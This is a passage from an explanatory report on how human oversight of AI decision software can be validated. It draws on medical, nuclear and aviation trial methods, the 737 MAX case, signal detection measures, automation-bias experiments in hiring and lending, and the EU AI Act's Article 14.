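The FDA treats validation as mainly qualitative and sets no pass mark, such as 14 of 15 participants completing a task correctly. The manufacturer defines success for each task beforehand and must explain any failure that could cause serious harm, even if it happens only once. Other regulators that rely on the international standard specify no sample size, according to *What is an appropriate sample size?* These trials look for design flaws. They can't show that reviewers catch 90% of wrong recommendations, one of the criteria in the warehouse example, because that takes many more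 test cases.

### AI devices and decision-support software

The FDA has begun to adapt this approach to software that advises people. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), still a draft in July 2026, notes that users may be unable to verify a model's recommendations for themselves, even with full information about how the model works. The risk of misreading the output is higher when users have little training in interpreting models, when they must act urgently, when the model has no evident biological mechanism and when its maker keeps updating it. All of these conditions except the one about biological mechanism could apply to dismissal software.

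When a manufacturer relies on information to control a risk, such as a warning that the model is less accurate for certain patients, the FDA recommends showing that users can find the information and apply it. For more complex devices, a manufacturer could study how clinicians interpret the outputs and what they then do. An employer could ask a vendor for similar evidence. It would show whether a manager who reads "chronic absence: 87%" takes the figure as the probability that the employee was absent, the probability that dismissal is justified, or something else.

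FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January, explains the four conditions advisory software must meet to fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. One is that the software must enable a health professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the text, includes the FDA's view that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review and automation bias increases under time pressure.

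Unlike the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, American law treats a person's ability to review the output as one reason to exempt software. The FDA does not examine exempt software before it goes on sale. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte expects the January changes to let more products reach the market without FDA review.

The FDA acknowledges that developers may need usability tests "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the condition. In other cases, a developer could presumably rely on a description of what the screen displays. An auditor at a hospital should ask whether anyone has watched doctors try to review a recommendation in the time they actually have. The same question would help with California's SB 947, which leaves "primarily relies" undefined. A personnel manager who has neither the time nor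 the records to check a recommendation is probably relying primarily on it, although the FDA's reasoning has no force in employment law.

### Nuclear control rooms

Several people share the work of oversight in a nuclear control room, so the trial has to test the whole crew. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), better known as NUREG-0711, sets out the criteria that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff use to review applications for new plants and changes to existing licences. The criteria cover the whole design process, so a successful final trial can't make up for poor preparation.

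The process has twelve elements. The applicant studies problems at earlier plants, decides which functions to automate and which to give to people, analyses each task, and identifies the human actions that matter most for safety. It then designs the screens, procedures and training and works out how many operators the plant needs. Specialists then verify that the control room provides everything the tasks require and follows accepted design principles. The auditor's checklist for dismissal software is a simpler version of this verification step.

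In the final trial, called integrated system validation, complete crews work through scenarios in a simulator that reproduces the control room and the plant's behaviour. A crew usually includes a supervisor and several reactor operators. Some scenarios are routine, while others combine an accident with failed instruments, such as a coolant leak followed ten minutes later by a pressure gauge that shows the wrong value. The participants should resemble the people who will run the plant and should not have helped to design it. The applicant has to test both a fully staffed shift and the smallest crew it wants permission to use.

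Evaluators measure whether the plant stays within safe limits, whether the crew completes the necessary actions in time, what its members understand about the state of the plant, and how heavy their workload is. A crew might keep the reactor safe by luck while misunderstanding the fault, and measuring only the plant would not reveal the misunderstanding. Likewise, a reviewer might correctly reject the dismissal of an employee on protected leave, but only because she knows him personally, and she would probably approve a similar dismissal of someone she doesn't know.

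The applicant decides before the trial which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help to explain the result. If crews fail one of the deciding measures, the applicant must find and resolve the cause before treating the design as validated. Failures and any other mismatches between the design and operators' needs go into a register of "human engineering discrepancies". An auditor can follow each entry from the original observation to the retest.

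The main weakness of these trials is the small number of crews. Simulator time is expensive and qualified operators are scarce, so even an extensive trial can't measure how often crews would fail in a rare accident. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) developed the NRC's method for this kind of trial in *Integrated System Validation*. They treat the conclusion as an inference that depends on how well the simulator represents the plant, how well the measures capture performance, whether the test design biases the result, and whether the statistics support it. For workplace software, it makes sense to check first how well the test system represents the real work, because a vendor's demonstration system with ten tidy cases doesn't represent a queue of 58 cases a day.

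### Crew error and AI in aircraft

Rule 25.1302 in both the American and European requirements for large aeroplanes covers the systems pilots use on the flight deck. The manufacturer must show that qualified and trained pilots can safely perform all the tasks associated with these systems. Controls and information must be clear and usable in a way that suits the urgency of the task. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help pilots manage errors reasonably expected in service.

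The last requirement assumes that competent people make mistakes. It excludes malicious acts and errors of skill in manual flying, but a manufacturer can't excuse a foreseeable slip by pointing to the training manual. Apart from automation bias, Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't address the overseer's own errors this explicitly. A comparable criterion for the dismissal software would be that a manager who approves the wrong employee's dismissal can notice and undo the mistake before the letter goes out.

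Manufacturers can show compliance in several ways, including analysis, comparison with existing designs, simulator evaluations and flight tests. They don't have to test every function in a full trial with crews, so some conclusions depend on assumptions about what pilots will do.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed an approach to AI with levels based on how people and software divide the work. At level 1, AI assists a person, for instance by suggesting a route. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, which EASA divides into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI performs tasks assigned to it in advance to help the person reach a goal. In collaboration, the person and the AI pursue a shared goal and can reassign tasks as the situation changes. At level 3, the AI acts much more independently.

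In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover levels 1 and 2 and address human factors as well as software reliability. Collaboration needs more evidence than assistance, because the designer has to show that the person knows which tasks the AI is handling at any moment and can take them back. A shift-planning tool that rearranges a rota while negotiating with a manager would need the same evidence. Testers could interrupt the manager halfway through and ask her which changes she has approved, which the software has made, and which are still suggestions.

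### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes mentioned earlier both happened shortly after take-off. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional flight-control software, not AI. It automatically moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. They could also use two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor and then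 adjust the stabiliser by hand.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) examined how Boeing had assessed the risk of unintended stabiliser movement. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and act immediately to counter it. If it continued, they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. Partly for this reason, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which carries less strict safety requirements than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

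These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but the test only moved the stabiliser in the way MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier forces on the control column and noticed the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause these effects.

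In the accidents, a false sensor reading activated MCAS and also set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The crews therefore had to pick out a stabiliser problem among several other warnings, some of which had begun before MCAS activated.

Three crews faced this kind of fault, and each responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the pilots countered several nose-down movements before the captain turned off the motor with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned the motor off again and completed the flight. On the next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The NTSB's account contains no sign that this crew used the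 cutout switches.

The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. This stopped the automatic movements but left the stabiliser nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Flight data suggest that the motor was reconnected about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more. The switches could stop MCAS without bringing the aircraft to a safe state.

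The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including reassessing the 737 MAX and other airliners taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a failure, developing better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and requiring systems that help crews identify the most urgent action.

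The board worked from preliminary accident reports and looked at the certification process, so its findings do not explain everything that happened on the two flights. It is uncertain what Boeing would have changed after a more realistic test, but the test would have given pilots a chance to show that the assumption about their response was wrong.

Trial results also depend on which pilots take part. HeraldNet reported that Clint Balog, who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, argued that better tests could help account for differences in skill and experience among airline pilots. An experienced test pilot might recognise a fault that would confuse a newly qualified first officer.

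After the first crash, the FAA ordered an expanded description of the procedure in the flight manual, including an instruction to set the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The second crash followed four months later. This supports the FDA's rule that a manufacturer should test revised instructions before relying on them, though it doesn't prove that the new text was useless, since the Ethiopian crew did use the switches.

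### Hiring, scheduling and claims software

Much of the method also works for office software. A vendor can list critical tasks, recruit suitable participants and investigate their mistakes. Defining success is difficult when people disagree about the right answer, as is reproducing the conditions when harm develops over weeks and no industry simulator exists.

The disagreement affects only some parts of a decision. In most workplace systems, some questions can be answered from records, while others depend on judgement.

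| Software | A record can settle | People may reasonably disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Was the absence protected leave? | Does this record justify dismissal or only a warning? |
| Hiring | Does the applicant hold the required licence? | Who would do the job best? |
| Scheduling | Does the rota include the legal rest period? | Who should work at Christmas? |
| Insurance claims | Was the policy in force on the day of the accident? | Is the claimant's account believable? |

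A trial for the questions in the middle column can work much like one for an infusion pump. The vendor includes cases in which the software gets the fact wrong and checks whether the participant notices.

For the disputed questions, a panel can judge each case beforehand without seeing the software's output. If all its members agree that an applicant deserves an interview, the trial can count a rejection as an error. The members may share a prejudice, so the panel should include people with different interests, such as workers' representatives. If the panel is divided, the trial should not score the decision, but it can still record whether the participant read the application and could give a reason that referred to it. The trial can also include pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and check whether participants treat them alike. This reveals inconsistency, but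 not errors that a participant makes on both applications.

Mistakes are harder to notice during a trial when the harm they cause is slow to appear. A pilot who makes the wrong choice sees the aircraft's nose drop, but a recruiter who wrongly rejects a candidate moves on to the next application and never sees that candidate again. Close calls are hard to notice for the same reason. The trial therefore needs a complete record of which documents each participant opened and when, and interviewers have to show participants their errors before asking about them.

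The time pressure also differs in that it comes from the queue of cases, since a wrong dismissal may not take effect for hours or days. In the warehouse example, reviewers had just under eight minutes a case, although a careful review took 15. An auditor should want trial results at both lengths, because the 15-minute trial shows whether the screen can support a careful review and the eight-minute trial shows how reviewers are likely to perform in practice. If reviewers succeed only with 15 minutes, redesigning the screen is unlikely to be enough.

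A simulator for office work is at least cheap to build. Reviewers already work at a screen, so a copy of the software with invented employees can look exactly like the software they normally use. Choosing the test cases is harder. Past cases are realistic, but a firm mostly knows about the mistakes that someone appealed against or happened to discover. A trial built only from these would leave out the errors that nobody noticed, which are probably harder to catch. Test designers should therefore add cases based on an analysis of how the software could fail.

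Auditors should also simulate the cause of a failure, which Boeing did not do. For example, if the connection to the leave database failed, 60 people would suddenly appear absent on the same morning. Their supervisors might start calling, and the reviewer's queue would double. She might recognise the pattern and halt the software, or she might rush through the cases to clear the backlog. Changing one employee's result by hand is an easier way to create a wrong recommendation, but auditors would not learn from it how she would respond to such a failure.

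Even in a good simulation, participants lack their ordinary motives, because they know that nobody will really lose a job and that their director won't see their decisions. They are also likely to be more alert than they would be after a year of mostly correct recommendations. The FDA warns that participants in early trials can be unrealistically careful, and the same is presumably true of anyone being observed at their desk. Since conditions at work are usually worse, failure in such a trial is strong evidence against an oversight arrangement, while success is weaker evidence in its favour.

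Vendors are better placed than employers to run the main trial. A vendor can recruit 15 personnel managers and 15 temporary clerks among its customers. The warehouse firm has only four reviewers, though it can test all of them. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, argues that human oversight under the AI Act is a risk control that the provider must implement and verify. Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Neither the paper nor Article 9 obliges a vendor to recruit 15 reviewers, but an employer can make a trial a condition of purchase and ask for the protocol and a list of every failure.

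A trial's result may no longer hold after the system is updated. For a modified medical device, the FDA accepts a new test limited to the tasks that the change affects. An AI vendor could follow the same rule when it moves a button. Replacing the underlying model is a bigger change, even if the screen stays the same, because the new model may make different mistakes from the ones reviewers have learned to look for.

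## Experiments on whether people correct faulty AI advice

Researchers test whether an AI system's advice causes mistakes by running experiments that compare people who see the advice with people who don't. A usability trial can show that a personnel manager approved a wrongful dismissal, but not whether she would have done so without the software.

Researchers usually prepare a set of cases and know which of the AI's recommendations are wrong, often because they wrote those themselves. They then randomly assign participants to decide with or without the advice. Suppose reviewers working alone spot 70% of the employees on protected leave, while reviewers who see a recommendation to dismiss spot only 50%. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes it unlikely that they differed much beforehand, so the advice probably caused most of the gap. In another version, participants decide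 each case alone, then see the advice and may change their answer, which shows how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Researchers can also score the AI alone on the same cases. An employer who says human review makes its software safer is claiming that the reviewer and the software together do better than the software alone, but few employers have tested this with their own staff.

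### Hits, misses and false alarms

The number of errors a reviewer catches is a poor measure of her ability, because she can catch more by rejecting more of the AI's outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose to separate ability from the tendency to reject using signal detection theory, a framework from the 1950s for studying how people pick out a signal, such as a faint sound, from background noise. In oversight, the signal is an error in the AI's output, and a reviewer's decision has one of four outcomes.

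| | Reviewer rejects it | Reviewer approves it |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The recommendation is right | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The term "correct rejection" is confusing here because it means that the reviewer correctly decides there is no error and approves the recommendation.

Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate, the share of real cases that a test detects. Response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error, given the same evidence. A nervous reviewer may reject a recommendation that a relaxed one accepts, even though both see the same signs of a mistake in the file.

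Suppose the dismissal software makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. The firm tries two ways to improve its reviewer's work. One is to warn her sternly that the software makes mistakes, and the other is to put the leave record on her screen.

| | Wrong ones rejected, of 10 | Right ones rejected, of 90 | Correct decisions, of 100 | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 9 | 86 | 1.3 |
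| After the warning | 8 | 30 | 68 | 1.3 |
| With the leave record on screen | 8 | 9 | 89 | 2.1 |

The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. At the start, the hit rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate 10%, so d′ is 0 − (−1.28), or about 1.3. After the warning the rates are 80% and 33%, and d′ is still about 1.3. The reviewer catches three more errors but can't tell right from wrong any better than before. What has changed is her response bias, which researchers often measure as

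c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that she is reluctant to reject recommendations, and hers falls from 0.64 to −0.21 after the warning. Someone who rejected 80% of all recommendations at random would catch as many errors as she does after the warning, but would have a d′ of zero. Both formulas assume that the evidence in right and wrong cases follows two normal curves of equal width, and they need an adjustment when a reviewer catches every error or none.

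Plain accuracy can also mislead. A reviewer who approved all 100 recommendations without reading them would make 90 correct decisions, more than in any row of the table. A reviewer who rejected everything would meet the warehouse firm's criterion of catching at least 90% of wrong recommendations, so the firm should add a limit on false alarms.

Rejecting readily may still be the right policy. If approving a wrongful dismissal is nine times as bad as sending back a justified one, the reviewer should reject whenever she thinks there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that the recommendation is wrong. In general, the threshold is the harm of rejecting a correct recommendation divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of approving a wrong one. Weighing these harms is a value judgement, which the firm should make openly instead of leaving it to each reviewer's temperament.

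Langer and colleagues extend the method to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which rejections were hits. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues, which overseers can miss if the screen is badly designed or they have too little time. The cues must also be available to reviewers, because a warning won't help them find protected leave in a file that doesn't mention it.

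### Older results on people and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a gap most researchers would call small.

This finding is consistent with people doing better with AI than without it. If a reviewer alone gets 70% of cases right, the software alone 90% and the two together 85%, the reviewer has improved a lot, but the pair counts as a loss because it did worse than the software. That loss matters for oversight, because the employer could have had 90% by leaving the reviewer out. She might still be worth having if the errors she catches are wrongful dismissals and the ones she adds are missed warnings. An average across all cases counts both kinds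 of error the same.

Combinations of people and AI did worst on decision tasks and tended to gain where people were already better than the AI. A reviewer therefore has the best chance of helping when she has information the software lacks, such as the reason for an absence.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by faulty AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them wrong. The wrong suggestions made both beginners and very experienced radiologists less accurate, though the most experienced were misled less.

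The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they provide little evidence about today's language models. Few took place in settings similar to a personnel department. Two later experiments involved decisions closer to those made in workplaces.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals for an experiment on discriminatory AI advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

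The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. For the hiring scenario, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending scenario, they received money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

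Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the fair model's advice, the generic model's advice or none. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had actually performed. The screen showed how the model graded every characteristic, so a participant could see that an applicant had gained points for being male. The researchers also told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

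Participants followed the discriminatory model about as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

The advice still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair model they favoured neither gender, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

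Even a slight tendency to follow a discriminatory model can produce unequal hiring. If a model recommends the man in each of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, and recruiters agree 55% of the time, they hire 550 men and 450 women. This disparity remains even though they have overridden the model 450 times, which looks like vigorous oversight. The participants were willing to reject advice, but they rejected the discriminatory model's advice no more readily than the fair model's.

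Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, more than automation bias. Participants' own preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, also affected whom they chose. These preferences had about the same influence with the fair model, the generic model and no model, so the experiment supports neither the worry that prejudiced people use a fair system to discriminate more precisely nor the hope that a fair system's advice will displace their prejudices.

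The incentives make it hard to judge these participants. Gender and nationality helped the generic model predict performance, so someone who refused to discriminate could expect to earn less. Many recruiters with a performance target face the same choice. The thirteen participants who later took part in interviews and workshops put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An employer could supply that guidance fairly cheaply, but the experiment did not test whether it would work.

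### Shortlists with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested racial bias in a task that looks more like ordinary recruitment. Their results come from 528 people in the United States whom they recruited online. About two in five said they had a little experience in hiring or managing staff.

Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men, and another two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The researchers matched these four for quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the AI never recommended him. Everyone completed one round without AI, one with neutral recommendations, one with moderate bias and one with severe bias. The researchers based the moderate level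 on simulations with three real language models. At the severe level, the AI recommended candidates of only one race.

For high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, the results were as follows.

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
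| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants counted as favouring white candidates when they shortlisted both of them and only one of the equally qualified candidates of another race. When they did this 90% of the time, each white candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others had a 55% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.58, well below the 0.80 that New York's bias audits use as a warning sign. Without AI, the two groups' chances were almost equal.

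Participants who rated the AI's advice as poor still followed it. When the advice was severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour those candidates. An auditor therefore can't rely on a recruiter's claim to ignore the advice.

In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". This slightly understates how readily participants accepted bias, since about nine in ten followed the AI even in the severe rounds, when it recommended nobody of one race. But they had little chance to notice a pattern, because each saw only one shortlist at each level of bias. An unbiased system might well pick two white candidates out of four equally good ones, so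 nobody could tell from the CVs that such a recommendation was wrong. The experiment therefore measures how far biased advice moves people, not how well they can find an error that the file would reveal, as the reviewer of dismissals must do.

The researchers removed 345 of the 2,300 rounds, or 15%, because the participant had shortlisted the unqualified candidate, which they took as a sign of inattention. This makes the comparison cleaner, but an employer can't discard the decisions of inattentive recruiters. The researchers removed another 429 rounds because of an error in the proportions of recommendations shown.

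The American participants followed the advice much more closely than the European professionals, perhaps because their candidates were equally good and the recommendation settled the choice. The European participants had applicants who differed, money at stake and a list of their own stated preferences in front of them. These explanations are guesses, because neither experiment varied these conditions. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier research is also inconsistent on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias.

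The advice in both experiments was simple, with grades in the European one and on-screen recommendations in the American one. A current language model can write a fluent paragraph about why a candidate suits the job, and neither experiment tested whether such a paragraph would make bias easier to spot or harder to resist.

### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have tried to improve people's use of AI advice by changing the interface, the training and the order of the work. The results are less consistent than employers would expect from most guidance on human oversight.

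**Explanations** can reduce overreliance, but according to the research that Wilson and colleagues review, the effect depends on the type of explanation, and explanations are more useful when the task is hard. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, every recommendation came with an explanation, and participants still followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Since no group saw recommendations without explanations, the experiment couldn't show whether the explanations helped. Explanations also take time to read, and reviewers with eight minutes a case don't have that time.

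Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from showing them how confident the system is in each output. In the European experiment, the warning about discrimination did not lead people to use the generic model less than the fair one. As with the explanations, no group used the generic model without the warning, so the warning's separate effect is unknown.

The University of Washington study tested an intervention closer to ordinary bias training. Half the participants took an implicit association test before they read the CVs, and the other half took it afterwards. The test is a five-minute sorting exercise that measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first shifted some choices about 13 percentage points away from racial stereotypes. For example, participants chose Black candidates for high-status jobs more often.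 But in the comparison of white and Asian candidates, the change was that participants chose Asian candidates less often for low-status jobs. The overall interaction was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons were. The exercise is short enough to be worth another trial, though it concerns racial stereotypes and might not help a reviewer who trusts attendance software too much.

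**Deciding before seeing the advice** makes the recommendation less likely to influence how the reviewer reads the file. According to research cited by Sterz and colleagues, the benefit is only partial and people accept the system less readily. If writing down a provisional view takes two minutes, the warehouse firm would need 33 more hours a month for its 1,000 cases, but only 80 minutes for the 40 dismissals. The firm would also get a record of every case in which the recommendation changed the reviewer's mind, which is useful even if her decisions don't improve.

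**Prompts to reflect** have a longer history in American courts, where they have been used to try to reduce racial and gender bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) list several measures: on-screen reminders that people are fallible, a slower pace, simpler tasks, and records that may reveal a pattern over many decisions. They caution that automation bias, unlike social bias, is mainly a problem of attention, so a measure that works for one may not work for the other. If a prompt appears in every case, busy reviewers may also click through it without reflecting.

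Any of these measures might only make reviewers more suspicious. A vendor that reports a rise in caught errors should also report false alarms, and an auditor should ask for the false alarm figure if it is missing.

Employers can also improve the advice. In the European experiment, removing gender and nationality from the model reduced gender discrimination more than telling people about the bias did. Accuracy fell from about 91% to 85% for hiring and from 92% to 85% for lending. The researchers didn't check these figures on a separate set of applicants, so the true accuracy of both models may be lower.

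### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

Laws that rely on people to correct AI advice may cause harm if people are bad at it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 policies and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests they cannot. Green also argues that requiring human oversight makes a flawed or controversial system look acceptable, so an agency adopts it without fixing the flaws. When the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

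Green proposes institutional oversight as a remedy. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification through a democratic process.

The main reply to Green is that the abilities he finds missing depend on how an organisation arranges the work. Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and treat effective oversight as something that design, training and working conditions can support. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* distinguishes subject experts from overseers trained specifically to detect AI failures, and most experiments have tested neither group. In a 2025 interview with the Financial Times, summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*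 (2025), Green himself cited overseers' tight schedules and the number of cases they have to review, both of which an employer could change.

The reply works against the claim that people can never oversee AI. A reviewer with the leave record and 15 minutes can find out whether an absence was lawful. The reply is much weaker for discrimination, where the evidence lies in a pattern across hundreds of decisions that no single reviewer sees. More time per case wouldn't have helped the participants in the University of Washington study. The institution has to count outcomes by group. Gaudeul and colleagues reach a similar view and recommend an integrated oversight system that monitors results and reviews overrides for bias.

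Both sides would accept oversight that has been shown to work, but they differ on what should happen until then. Under Green's proposal the agency may not use the system, while under most current law the employer may use it and try to improve oversight along the way. Green's position seems right for dismissals, where people can lose their jobs if oversight fails, but it would be excessive for a tool that suggests training courses. It also needs adapting for private companies, whose software isn't subject to a public vote. The nearest equivalent is probably agreement with a works council or union.

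### What the duty to remain aware can require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the legislative history contains no explanation of why it names only this one.

Under the least demanding reading of Article 14, a vendor complies by adding a notice about automation bias to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading but see a considerable risk that vendors will choose it. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, vendors must take measures that reduce the likelihood of automation bias, and someone must assess whether overseers are actually aware of it. Their interpretation fits the purpose of Article 14 better, but no court has confirmed it, and vendors could use the word "aware" to argue for the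 less demanding one.

The text of Article 14 places the duty only on the vendor, which has less control than the employer. The vendor designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer handles and how tired she gets. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore consider it plausible to read the employer's duty to provide competence, training and support under Article 26(2) as including awareness of automation bias, as far as the employer controls its causes.

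Proving a breach would be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad approval doesn't show that the software caused the error, because the reviewer might have made the same decision alone. Proof would normally require evidence from many decisions or an experiment, and re-enacting a firm's review process for a lawsuit could be prohibitively expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions, the information overseers received, and when they made decisions. An auditor can collect the same material before any dispute.

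The parties may disagree about what an unbiased decision would have been. A vendor might define fairness as a selection ratio of at least 0.80 between groups, while the employer accepts 0.75 for a small pool of applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that neither figure binds the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law, and that this law has relied more on context than on statistics.

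They also foresee a perverse incentive. Because overreliance is the only bias the Act names, a vendor can protect itself by encouraging overseers to doubt and reject its software's outputs, such as by building in a stern warning like the one in the earlier example. The extra rejections harm the employer and may also harm the people concerned. For example, an overcautious recruiter might turn down an applicant whom a hiring tool recommended for good reasons.

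Article 14's oversight duty doesn't apply to a tool that its vendor classifies as exempt under Article 6(3), for instance because the tool isn't meant to influence an assessment that a human has already completed. The vendor decides this itself, and automation bias is one reason its decision might be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that vendors should have to check their safeguards against automation bias before they claim the exemption.

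Complying with the AI Act may not satisfy data protection law. In the SCHUFA case, which involved a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether a lender based its final decision decisively on an automated score, even though a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier read the case to mean that a decision can count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even when everyone involved is fully aware of automation bias.

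They propose that technical standards include a clause obliging vendors, and ideally employers, to keep up with research on how people interact with AI. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require such costly testing for every high-risk system. The draft European standard published in August 2026 has a heading on such testing, so the committee has at least seen the idea. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, supports a similar approach by defining effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

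### Applying laboratory results to one workplace

An auditor can use the University of Washington results to reject an employer's argument that bias in its screening tool can't matter because a recruiter reviews every shortlist. The results don't show that this employer's recruiters discriminated. The auditor can ask the employer for its own evidence to support the claim, and record a finding if it has none.

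Favourable results transfer less easily to the workplace. A vendor may cite an experiment in which explanations improved sensitivity, but that experiment might have used students, unlimited time and images of birds. Before accepting the result, an auditor should check how the experiment compares with the workplace in its participants, time per case, kind of error and error rate. The error rate is easy to overlook, but people who rarely encounter errors have less reason to keep looking for them. Participants in the University of Washington study saw biased advice in half of their rounds, whereas 5% of recommendations are wrong in the warehouse example.

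People in an experiment, like those in a usability trial, are probably more alert than reviewers at work. But they lack a professional's knowledge of the job and its records, so an employer could fairly object that its own reviewers would do better. The European experiment only partly addresses this objection. Its participants were professionals, but they predicted how many sums a stranger could add up or how much money a stranger would pay back.

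An experiment reports an average over hundreds of people, which may not describe the warehouse firm's four reviewers. The firm could run the comparison itself by having them judge invented cases, half with the software's recommendation and half without. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% without advice to 60% with it, the firm would need roughly 80 wrong cases in each half, and more if the reviewers differ a lot from one another. Adding as many correct cases to measure false alarms brings the total to 320, or 80 hours of work at 15 minutes each. Mixing known errors into the reviewers' normal caseload takes less time and keeps their ordinary working conditions, but it shows only how many errors they miss, not whether the software's advice made them miss more.

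## Planted errors and repeated skill checks

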